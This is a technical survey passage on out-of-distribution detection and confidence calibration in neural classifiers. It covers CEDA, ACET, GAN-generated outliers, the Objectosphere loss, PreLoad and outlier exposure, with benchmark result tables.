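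*Exactness at Inference* (2026) remarks that people often overstate the scope of the theorem, which is about ReLU networks. In some other designs the logits cannot grow without limit. For example, layer normalisation rescales the signals separately for each input, which keeps the outputs of later layers bounded. Bounded logits can still give high confidence, since with two classes a gap of 10 between the logits is enough for 99.995%.

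The theorem also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but image pixels have minimum and maximum values. The theorem applies more directly to tables of measurements. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) created test cases from patient records by multiplying one variable by a chosen factor.

### Low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues' first remedy was to train on noise images as well as real ones. They made half of the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred all of it and restored the contrast. The loss adds a penalty for confidence on a noise image z:

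average cross-entropy on training examples + λ · average of maxₖ ln pₖ(z)

The largest of K probabilities can't be lower than 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when they are all equal, so the penalty pushes predictions on noise towards uniform. With λ = 1, half of each training batch was noise. The researchers called this method CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation.

The second remedy, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), applies the penalty to the worst point near each noise image. Before each update, the training program searches in 40 small steps for the change to the image that raises confidence most, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the mean confidence of three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and worst-case noise has been altered by the experimenters to maximise confidence.

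| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classroom photographs | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

A small change to a noise image brought the CEDA network's confidence back up to 98.5%. Only ACET kept confidence low after such changes. Both methods also lowered confidence on the house numbers in SVHN, which neither network had seen in training. With familiar inputs as the positives, FPR95 on SVHN fell from 78% to 15% with CEDA and to 12% with ACET. The low confidence on noise did not extend to new classes of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, FPR95 stayed between 71% and 72% for all three networks.

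Hein and colleagues found almost no difference in test error between the methods. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.9% with both standard training and CEDA, and 8.4% with ACET. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 32.0% with standard training to 32.7% with CEDA and 32.2% with ACET. On MNIST, CEDA raised the error from 0.51% to 0.74%, which is a small absolute change but means about 45% more mistakes.

Calibration on familiar images hardly changed either. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 3.8 points with standard training and by 3.2 with ACET.

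To test the theorem, they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For networks with standard training, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. ACET raised it to 45 on CIFAR-10, 50 on SVHN and about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. As the theorem predicts, ACET could raise the factor needed to reach high confidence but could not prevent high confidence altogether.

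The same experiment shows that overconfidence also affects valid images. When the researchers brought the scaled noise back into the permitted range of pixel values, the standard networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Networks trained with ACET were that confident on 0% of the images for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for SVHN.

### Generated samples at the edge of the data

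A year earlier, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) had taken a different approach in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They reasoned that outside samples close to the training data would be more useful than samples spread over the whole input space. Their confidence loss is:

average of −ln p_y(x) over training examples + β · average of KL(u‖p(x)) over outside samples

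The second term is the same penalty that label smoothing uses, the divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution u. The confidence loss applies it only to outside samples and keeps one-hot targets for the known classes, whereas label smoothing applies it to the training examples.

In a two-dimensional example with two classes, a network trained with 100 outside samples scattered over a large square was overconfident in areas near the data. When the researchers drew the same number from a smaller square around the data, the network was unsure everywhere in the large square except near the two classes.

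For images, they produced outside samples with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. In the standard version, the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues added the classifier's uncertainty to its loss, so that it minimises:

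average of β · KL(u‖p(x)) + ln(1 − D(x)) over generated images

The first part of the generator's loss is low for images on which the classifier has low confidence, and the second is low for images that the discriminator classifies as real. Balancing the two should produce images at the edge of the training data. Each training step updates the discriminator, then the generator, and finally the classifier, which learns to give uniform predictions on the generated images.

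The table shows the percentage of novel images that a 13-layer network detected at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. This equals 100% minus FPR95 when familiar images are the positives. In the column for real outliers, networks trained on SVHN used CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and vice versa. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes.

| Trained on | Novel images | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss, real outliers | Confidence loss, generator |
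|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

House numbers were poor outliers for training the CIFAR-10 network, which learned to detect them almost perfectly but detected scenes slightly less well than with cross-entropy alone. Using the generator improved detection of both house numbers and scenes.

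With the generator, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the generator cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 18.5% to 14.6%. Temperature scaling alone cut it to 7.1%, and combining the two lowered it slightly further, to 6.2%. On SVHN, ECE after temperature scaling was 2.8% with cross-entropy and 1.4% with the generator.

The detection results need some caution because the researchers tuned β and other settings on 1,000 images from each of the outside datasets, so the settings were partly fitted to the kinds of images used in the test. Their CIFAR-10 baseline was also weak. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from LSUN was 41%, so it was usually more confident on LSUN's scenes than on CIFAR-10 images. The generator raised this to 75%. Hein and colleagues' ordinary ResNet, which had 91% accuracy, reached an AUROC of 87% on LSUN's classroom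 photographs without any outside samples.

### Objections to the generator

In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) objected that samples at the edge of the data make the classifier unsure only there. They reversed the generator's goal, training it to produce images that were outside the training data but that the classifier was confident about. They then trained the classifier to be unsure of those images. On handwritten characters, the new generator produced images that looked like well-formed but incomplete parts of characters, while Lee and colleagues' version produced complete characters. For CIFAR-10 networks, the change raised AUROC by about 12% on average over three sets of novel images.

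In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) made the more basic criticism that low confidence at the edge of the data need not spread outwards, as Lee and colleagues had hoped it would. Hein's theorem also applies to Lee's networks, so confidence stays low along a ray only if at least two classes tie exactly for the largest slope. The confidence loss does not enforce such ties in the regions that extend to infinity, and Vernekar and colleagues considered them highly unlikely to arise by chance.

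They tested this with two classes of points in a plane. A network trained to give uniform predictions on outliers just around the classes was highly confident about many points farther away. Another network, trained on the same outliers with an extra "reject" class, assigned distant test points to that class. When they instead drew the training outliers from the entire test area, both methods worked.

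Rejecting unknown inputs is easier with an extra class, because its logit only needs the steepest slope. If the known classes have logits 2t and t and the extra class has 3t, the extra class's probability is 99.3% at t = 5 and keeps rising as t increases. Vernekar and colleagues had no proof that training would find such a solution.

Vernekar and colleagues also questioned whether the generator covers the whole boundary of the data. Lee and colleagues had demonstrated it in two dimensions with a classifier that had already learned from outliers near the data. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the generator without first giving the classifier such outliers, it produced samples close to the data but left parts of the boundary uncovered, despite a lot of tuning. They expected coverage to be even harder in higher dimensions.

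### Background classes and the Objectosphere

Object detectors had long used an extra class, usually called a background class, for parts of an image that contain nothing of interest. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) compared this approach with two new losses in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. They distinguished outside classes that appear in training from those that appear only at test time, which a background class may fail to catch even if it learns to recognise the others.

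Their entropic open-set loss has no extra class. It is −ln p_y(x) for an example of a known class y, and for an outside example it is:

−(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x)

This equals KL(u‖p) + ln K, so the loss differs from Lee and colleagues' confidence loss only by a constant and by the weight on outside examples.

The Objectosphere loss builds on an observation about features, the vector F(x) of activations just before the last layer. In an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits, the average length of this vector was 95 for digits but only 32 for characters of the Devanagari script, which the network had never seen. The loss enlarges this difference by adding a term to the entropic loss:

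- for a known example: λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²
- for an outside example: λ · ‖F(x)‖²

The first term penalises known examples whose features are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and the second shrinks the features of outside examples towards zero. If the last layer has no constant terms, zero features make all the logits zero and the probabilities exactly uniform. The entropic loss alone can reach the same minimum with long features at right angles to every class's weights, but a small change to those features can produce a confident prediction. With the added term, zero features are the only minimum. In the experiment with Devanagari, the average feature length was 77 for digits and 2 for the unknown characters.

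Dhamija and colleagues argued that AUROC-style summaries hide how a system performs at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. They used a measure that combines accuracy with detection instead. They set the threshold so that a fixed share of unknown images passed as known, then measured the share of all known images that the network classified correctly with a score above that threshold.

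In the first test in the table, the known classes are MNIST digits and the outside training examples are handwritten letters. In the other two, the known classes are the CIFAR-10 classes and the outside training examples come from half of CIFAR-100's broad categories. The "CIFAR-100" unknowns come from the other half. The scaled Objectosphere score multiplies each probability by the length of the feature vector. The researchers reported it only where it improved on the unscaled score.

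| Unknown images | Unknowns accepted | Ordinary softmax | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere | Scaled Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 0.1% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | – |
| Devanagari | 1% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | – |
| Devanagari | 10% | 90.1% | 93.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% | – |
| SVHN | 0.1% | 29.5% | 30.2% | 23.4% | 33.9% | 39.0% |
| SVHN | 1% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
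| SVHN | 10% | 64.7% | 69.8% | 62.1% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 51.4% | 60.5% | 58.6% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

The new losses had a large advantage on characters but a much smaller one on photographs. On SVHN, the background class beat the entropic loss at every rate, including 0.01%, where it scored 20% and the entropic loss scored 11%. The entropic loss also did worse there than the ordinary network, which was trained without outside examples. The background class beat the unscaled Objectosphere loss too, at 0.01% and 10%. Only the scaled score was consistently best on photographs, so controlling the length of the features seems to matter more than uniform predictions.

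The choice of outside examples also mattered. Training on letters protected the digit network against CIFAR photographs, but training on CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters, which look much more like digits.

Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021) tried the same methods on chemicals in *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*. Raman spectroscopy identifies a substance from the light it scatters. Their network had to recognise 20 amino acids, and its training included ten other chemicals as outside examples. Ten more chemicals appeared only in the test. With ordinary softmax confidence and a threshold of 99%, the network accepted 10% of the spectra of unseen chemicals as amino acids and rejected 7% of real amino acids. The entropic loss and the Objectosphere loss both reduced false acceptances to zero. The entropic loss rejected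 2.4% of real amino acids, and the Objectosphere loss rejected 0.3%. Accuracy on the known chemicals was close to 100% with every method, so this was an easier problem than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

### An extra class or uniform predictions

With unlimited data, the two approaches learn from the same information. Let r be the probability that a given input in the training mix comes from the known classes rather than the outliers, and let πₖ be the probability of class k if it does. As with label smoothing, the best predictions equal the average targets:

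- with an extra class: pₖ = rπₖ for each known class, and 1 − r for the extra one
- with uniform targets: pₖ = rπₖ + (1 − r)/K

The second line is the solution for label smoothing with α replaced by 1 − r. Training for uniform predictions on outliers therefore amounts to label smoothing whose strength depends on how unfamiliar the input is. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that, for these ideal solutions, the detection scores of both methods are functions of r and π.

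Uniform targets combine how ambiguous an input is among the known classes and how likely it is to be an outlier into one number. With ten classes, an image that certainly belongs to a known class, but whose most likely class has a probability of 55%, gets a confidence of 55%. An image that is equally likely to be an outlier or a perfectly clear example of a known class gets the same confidence. An extra class for outliers would have a probability of 0% for the first image and 50% for the second, so a user could tell an ambiguous input from a novel one.

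These formulas hold only where the training data include familiar inputs or outliers, and early experiments on other inputs gave conflicting results. Lee and colleagues found that adding an extra class worked worse than training for uniform predictions. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and SVHN as the outliers, both methods detected more than 99% of SVHN images. On LSUN scenes, the AUROC was only 6% for the extra class and 35% for uniform predictions. Lee and colleagues suggested that the extra class had overfitted to SVHN's house numbers. But both results are worse than guessing and worse than the ordinary network's 41%, so they are stronger evidence about the choice of outliers than about which method is better. Vernekar and colleagues thought the extra class might have done worse because the outliers covered the boundary poorly. Researchers still test both methods, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*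 (2026) does for plant diseases.

### When an extra class provably works

An ordinary extra class gives no guarantee far from the data, because its logit is also linear there and a known class may have a steeper slope. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) solved this by squaring the features in the extra class's logit:

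z_extra(x) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(x)² + b, with every wᵢ > 0

Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow linearly, so their squares grow quadratically and eventually exceed any linear logit. For example, if the known classes have logits 2t and t and the extra class has 0.1t², the extra class's logit is lower than the highest known logit at t = 10 (10 against 20), equal to it at t = 20, and higher at t = 30 (90 against 60). The researchers proved that with this design, called PreLoad, no known class's probability can tend to 1 along any ray, whatever the architecture. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class has the highest probability far enough out in almost every direction, under a mild condition similar to Hein's.

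The experiments compared PreLoad with an ordinary extra class and with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make uniform predictions on outliers. All three methods used 300,000 varied images as outliers. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five runs, with familiar inputs as the positives. "Nearby" covers six test sets of other photographs, clothing and noise. "Far" is random noise multiplied by 10,000.

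| Trained on | Novel inputs | Standard | Uniform predictions | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Nearby | 23.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN | Far | 99.4% | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearby | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearby | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

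The ordinary extra class worked unreliably far from the data. Its average of 20% is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give, which fits the large variation between runs that Rashid and colleagues report. PreLoad worked every time. On nearby inputs, the squared features made little difference, and both kinds of extra class did better than uniform predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

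The ranking was different on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which are shifted inputs. The networks trained for uniform predictions had the lowest ECE. The network with an ordinary extra class had one of the highest, though still lower than the network with standard training, possibly because corrupted images resemble outliers and the extra class takes probability away from the right answer.

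## Outlier exposure, 2018: training on a large set of real outliers

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 had shown that a network may learn little from the wrong outliers, and Lee and colleagues had tried to solve this by generating outliers close to the training data. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took the simpler approach of training on large, varied collections of real images and text, which are easy to download. They expected a network that learned to be unsure about such a collection to be unsure about other kinds of novel input too. They called the method outlier exposure (OE).

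### The loss

For a classifier, outlier exposure minimises:

average of −ln p_y(x) over training examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′) over auxiliary outliers

The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on an outlier x′. It differs from the penalty in Lee and colleagues' confidence loss only by the constant ln K, so the source of the outliers was the new element. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They noted that the class frequencies could replace the uniform target if some classes were much more common than others, but the uniform target worked well enough on their data.

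Suppose a network with ten classes gives an outlier 99% confidence in one class and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The outlier term is then 6.1, compared with its minimum of ln 10, or 2.3, for a uniform prediction. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K, which is 0.89 for the leading class and about −0.1 for each of the others. The next training step therefore lowers the leading logit and raises the other nine. *AOE* (2026) calls this shrinking of the differences between logits "over-softening" and treats it as a flaw of the uniform target.

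In the general form of the method, the first term can be any training loss, and the second can be any loss that teaches the model to score outliers worse than familiar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues used other versions for models that estimate the probability of an image or a text.

### Fine-tuning step by step

Most of the experiments added outlier exposure to a network that had already finished its ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the procedure was:

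1. Train a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on the known classes for 100 epochs (passes through the training set).
2. Copy the network and lower the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.
3. At each step, draw a batch of training examples and a batch of outliers, compute the two terms of the loss, and update all the weights.
4. Stop after 10 epochs, counted by the size of the familiar training set.
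5. At test time, compute the network's confidence as usual and flag inputs whose confidence is below a threshold.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* used the same training schedule and paired each batch of 128 familiar images with 256 outliers. Fine-tuning is short enough that Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of their largest collection of 80 million images. For text, they trained a two-layer recurrent network for 5 epochs and fine-tuned it for 2.

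A network can also train with the outliers from the start. On CIFAR-10, this gave better detection and fewer classification errors than fine-tuning, but it took more time and sometimes more memory.

### Keeping training and test outliers apart

The auxiliary outliers must not overlap with the test outliers. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the network recognises a category it was trained on. Nobody can list every kind of novel input before deployment, so the test has to measure whether the network can detect kinds of outliers that were absent from training.

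For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 (a set of scene photographs), they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and removed the 1,000 classes of the standard version. For text classifiers, they used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

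The researchers also chose settings without using the test outliers. They chose λ using artificial outliers, such as uniform noise, blends of two training images, and images cut into 16 patches and rearranged.

Removing duplicate images leaves other pictures of the same classes in the auxiliary set. An auxiliary picture of a dog teaches a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about dogs, which it should recognise, and auxiliary pictures of scenes make a test on scenes easier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in the code repository *outlier exposure*, offered a cleaned set of 300,000 images that excludes the classes in CIFAR and in the scene collections Places and LSUN. Another reason the original collection is no longer the standard choice is that its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

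### The ideal output

With unlimited data, one can work out what outlier exposure teaches at each input x. Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar data there, p_out(x) the density of auxiliary outliers, and πₖ the true probability of class k for a familiar input. The contribution of x to the expected loss is:

−p_in(x) Σₖ πₖ ln pₖ − λ p_out(x) Σₖ (1/K) ln pₖ

As with label smoothing, the best prediction is the weighted average of the two targets, here the true probabilities and the uniform distribution:

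pₖ = [p_in(x) πₖ + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* contains a full proof of the earlier formula for uniform targets, pₖ = rπₖ + (1 − r)/K, with r = p_in/(p_in + λp_out). The table gives the ideal confidence for ten classes when the label of a familiar input is certain.

| Density of outliers relative to familiar data | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
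| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-tenth | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Ten times | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Confidence falls gradually towards a minimum of 0.10 as outliers become more common. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the density of the outliers. As with label smoothing, the ideal network loses no accuracy, so any loss in practice must come from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. The formula does not cover inputs where both densities are zero, so the network's response to a new kind of outlier depends on how it generalises.

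With uniform targets for outliers, even an ideal network can fail to separate familiar inputs from outliers, because an ambiguous familiar input can also get a uniform prediction. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is uniform. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, the network gives the same output for that side of the coin as for a chip, although the two are easy to tell apart.

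### Label smoothing as a special case

If the outliers are the training inputs themselves, p_out equals p_in everywhere and the ideal output becomes:

pₖ = (πₖ + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

This is the ideal output of label smoothing with α = λ/(1 + λ). The losses also match, apart from a constant factor of 1 + λ. A weight of λ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1/3, and λ = 1 to α = 1/2. The usual smoothing rate of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 1/9, the relative weight of the uniform penalty found earlier.

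Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, used this connection to explain why label smoothing made detection worse in their experiments. They argued that label smoothing treats the familiar examples as if they were outliers.

### Detection results

Hendrycks and colleagues counted outliers as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers. It is not comparable with the figures in the previous section. For text, they used a threshold that catches 90% of the outliers (FPR90).

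The figures in the tables below are averages over ten runs and, for each network, eight to ten test sets. 20 Newsgroups contains online discussion posts, TREC contains questions sorted by type, and SST contains film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Familiar data | Measure | FPR before | FPR with OE | AUROC before | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | FPR95 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
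| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FPR95 | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | FPR95 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | FPR90 | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | FPR90 | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | FPR90 | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

With outlier exposure, a CIFAR-10 detector set to catch 95% of outliers wrongly flags about 10% of familiar images, down from 35%. This error rate is called FPR95. The SVHN network saw only ordinary web images as outliers in training, but its FPR95 also fell on quite different inputs, from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters.

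The averages hide much weaker results on some novel classes that resemble the known ones:

| Familiar data | Novel images | FPR95 before | FPR95 with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% |

The CIFAR-100 network hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and the Places365 network did not improve on unfamiliar kinds of scene. The Tiny ImageNet network was the exception, but its auxiliary outliers and these test images came from different classes of the same larger ImageNet collection, which may have made the test easier.

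*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* later found the same weakness after replacing 80 Million Tiny Images with about 9 million photographs from OpenImages and training the networks from scratch. With familiar inputs as the positives, outlier exposure lowered the mean FPR95 from 53% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 35% for CIFAR-100. But when CIFAR-10 images were the outliers for the CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 rose from 81% to 85%.

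Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a classifier with an extra "reject" class detected outliers less well than one with uniform targets. The difference disappeared in the 2022 comparison, which used the same training procedure for both methods. The mean FPR95 across all settings was 19.5% for uniform targets and 19.3% to 19.6% for an extra class, depending on how the researchers computed the score.

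### Other scores and detectors

Confidence uses only the largest class probability, but outlier exposure trains all K class probabilities to be equal on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tried scoring inputs by the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which uses all of them. This score lowered FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10. For the Tiny ImageNet network, it raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned to respond differently to noise, but its largest probability did not show this well.

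Outlier exposure also improved a detector with a separate output for confidence. The detector's FPR95 fell from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet and from 47.9% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure also raised mean AUROC from 88.8% to 97.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave each class an independent probability, so that the probabilities need not sum to 1.

### Accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error rate to 4.26% and FPR95 to 6.2%.

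Fine-tuning reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because of this choice of λ, so outlier exposure may do more harm at other strengths. In the 2022 comparison with OpenImages, accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Other researchers found larger losses, which *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes partly to contradictory gradients. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) warns that accuracy can fall when outliers resemble the known classes.

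### Real and generated outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with generated ones. They trained a classifier together with a generator, using Lee and colleagues' code and default settings, and then fine-tuned the same classifier on real outliers.

| Familiar data | Measure | Standard | Generator | Generator, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
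| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The generator improved AUROC slightly on both datasets but made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10. Real outliers brought much larger gains. The generator did poorly partly because the test was stricter, since a single network had to detect every kind of outlier, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a separate one for each test set. The comparison also leaves open whether generated outliers help where no suitable real ones exist. The researchers could not run the comparison on Tiny ImageNet, Places365 or text because the generator was too unstable to produce usable samples.

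### Models that estimate probability density

PixelCNN++, a density model that estimates how probable an image is by predicting it one pixel at a time, often gave novel images a higher probability than images like those it was trained on. After training on CIFAR-10, it gave SVHN's house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images, so using low probability to detect them yielded an AUROC of only 15.8%.

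There are no class probabilities to make uniform here, so Hendrycks and colleagues compared pairs of images. Let nll be the negative log of the probability that the model gives to an image. For a familiar image x and an outlier x′, the added loss is:

max(0, number of pixels + nll(x) − nll(x′))

The margin loss is zero only when the outlier's negative log-likelihood is higher than the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the AUROC on SVHN to 75.8%, and the mean AUROC over eight test sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. However, at the threshold that detects 95% of SVHN images, the model still wrongly flagged 87% of CIFAR-10 images as outliers.

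The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models trained on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. The added loss pushed the models' next-token predictions towards uniform on sequences from WikiText-2. The researchers then tested how well the models distinguished Penn Treebank from web text such as emails and product reviews. Mean AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for the word-level model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for the character-level model. Both before and after fine-tuning, however, catching 90% of the weblog sequences with the character-level model meant flagging every Penn Treebank sequence too.

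### Calibration on mixed test data

Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration on equal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers, whereas the usual test contains only familiar inputs. They counted every answer on an outlier as wrong, so even a classifier that got every familiar input right would have an accuracy of only 50%. A calibrated classifier would need very low confidence on the outliers.

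They applied temperature scaling to both the original and fine-tuned networks, using held-out familiar examples. They then grouped the predictions into bins of about 100 and computed the root mean square (RMS) gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. They also reported the mean absolute gap, which is ECE with equally filled bins.

| Familiar data | RMS gap, temperature scaling | RMS gap, with OE | Mean gap, temperature scaling | Mean gap, with OE |
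|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

Outlier exposure roughly halved the error on three datasets and cut it by more than three-quarters on SVHN. Temperature scaling was at a disadvantage because its temperature was fitted only to familiar examples, not outliers. The results therefore mostly show again that outlier exposure lowers confidence on outliers.

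The 2018 experiments do not show better calibration on familiar inputs. Lee and Cheon separately found that ECE rose after outlier exposure, from 3.9% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.1% to 14.8% on CIFAR-100. The 2018 experiments also did not test whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar inputs alone.

Even if a network's predictions on outliers are perfectly uniform, some miscalibration remains because its confidence cannot be lower than 1/K. With ten classes, it is 10% confident in an answer that is certain to be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the confidence p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with equally dense outliers and λ = 0.5, a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.67, which is r, the probability that the input is familiar when there is one outlier for every two familiar inputs. The correction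 reduced the RMS gap of the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network from 9.3% to 6.7%, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where 1/K is much smaller.

### What made outliers useful

The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers flagged. The tests had one outlier for every five familiar inputs, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%. AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only ten classes, and using it as outliers for a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved on the baseline. In contrast, 50,000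 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the full collection.

How realistic the outliers were also mattered. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. In contrast, Hein and colleagues' noise images had helped to detect images of house numbers.

The auxiliary outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. Using web photographs as outliers raised the AUPR of a digit network trained on MNIST from 94.2% to 97.0%, and the SVHN network learned to detect emojis as outliers after training on similar photographs. Replacing Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC of the film-review classifier only from 89.3% to 90.1%. Such transfer is not guaranteed, however. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment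 Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived an upper bound on the expected loss on familiar data and unseen outliers. The bound grows with the distance between the auxiliary and the unseen outliers, so a large distance weakens the guarantee, though the actual loss may still be low.

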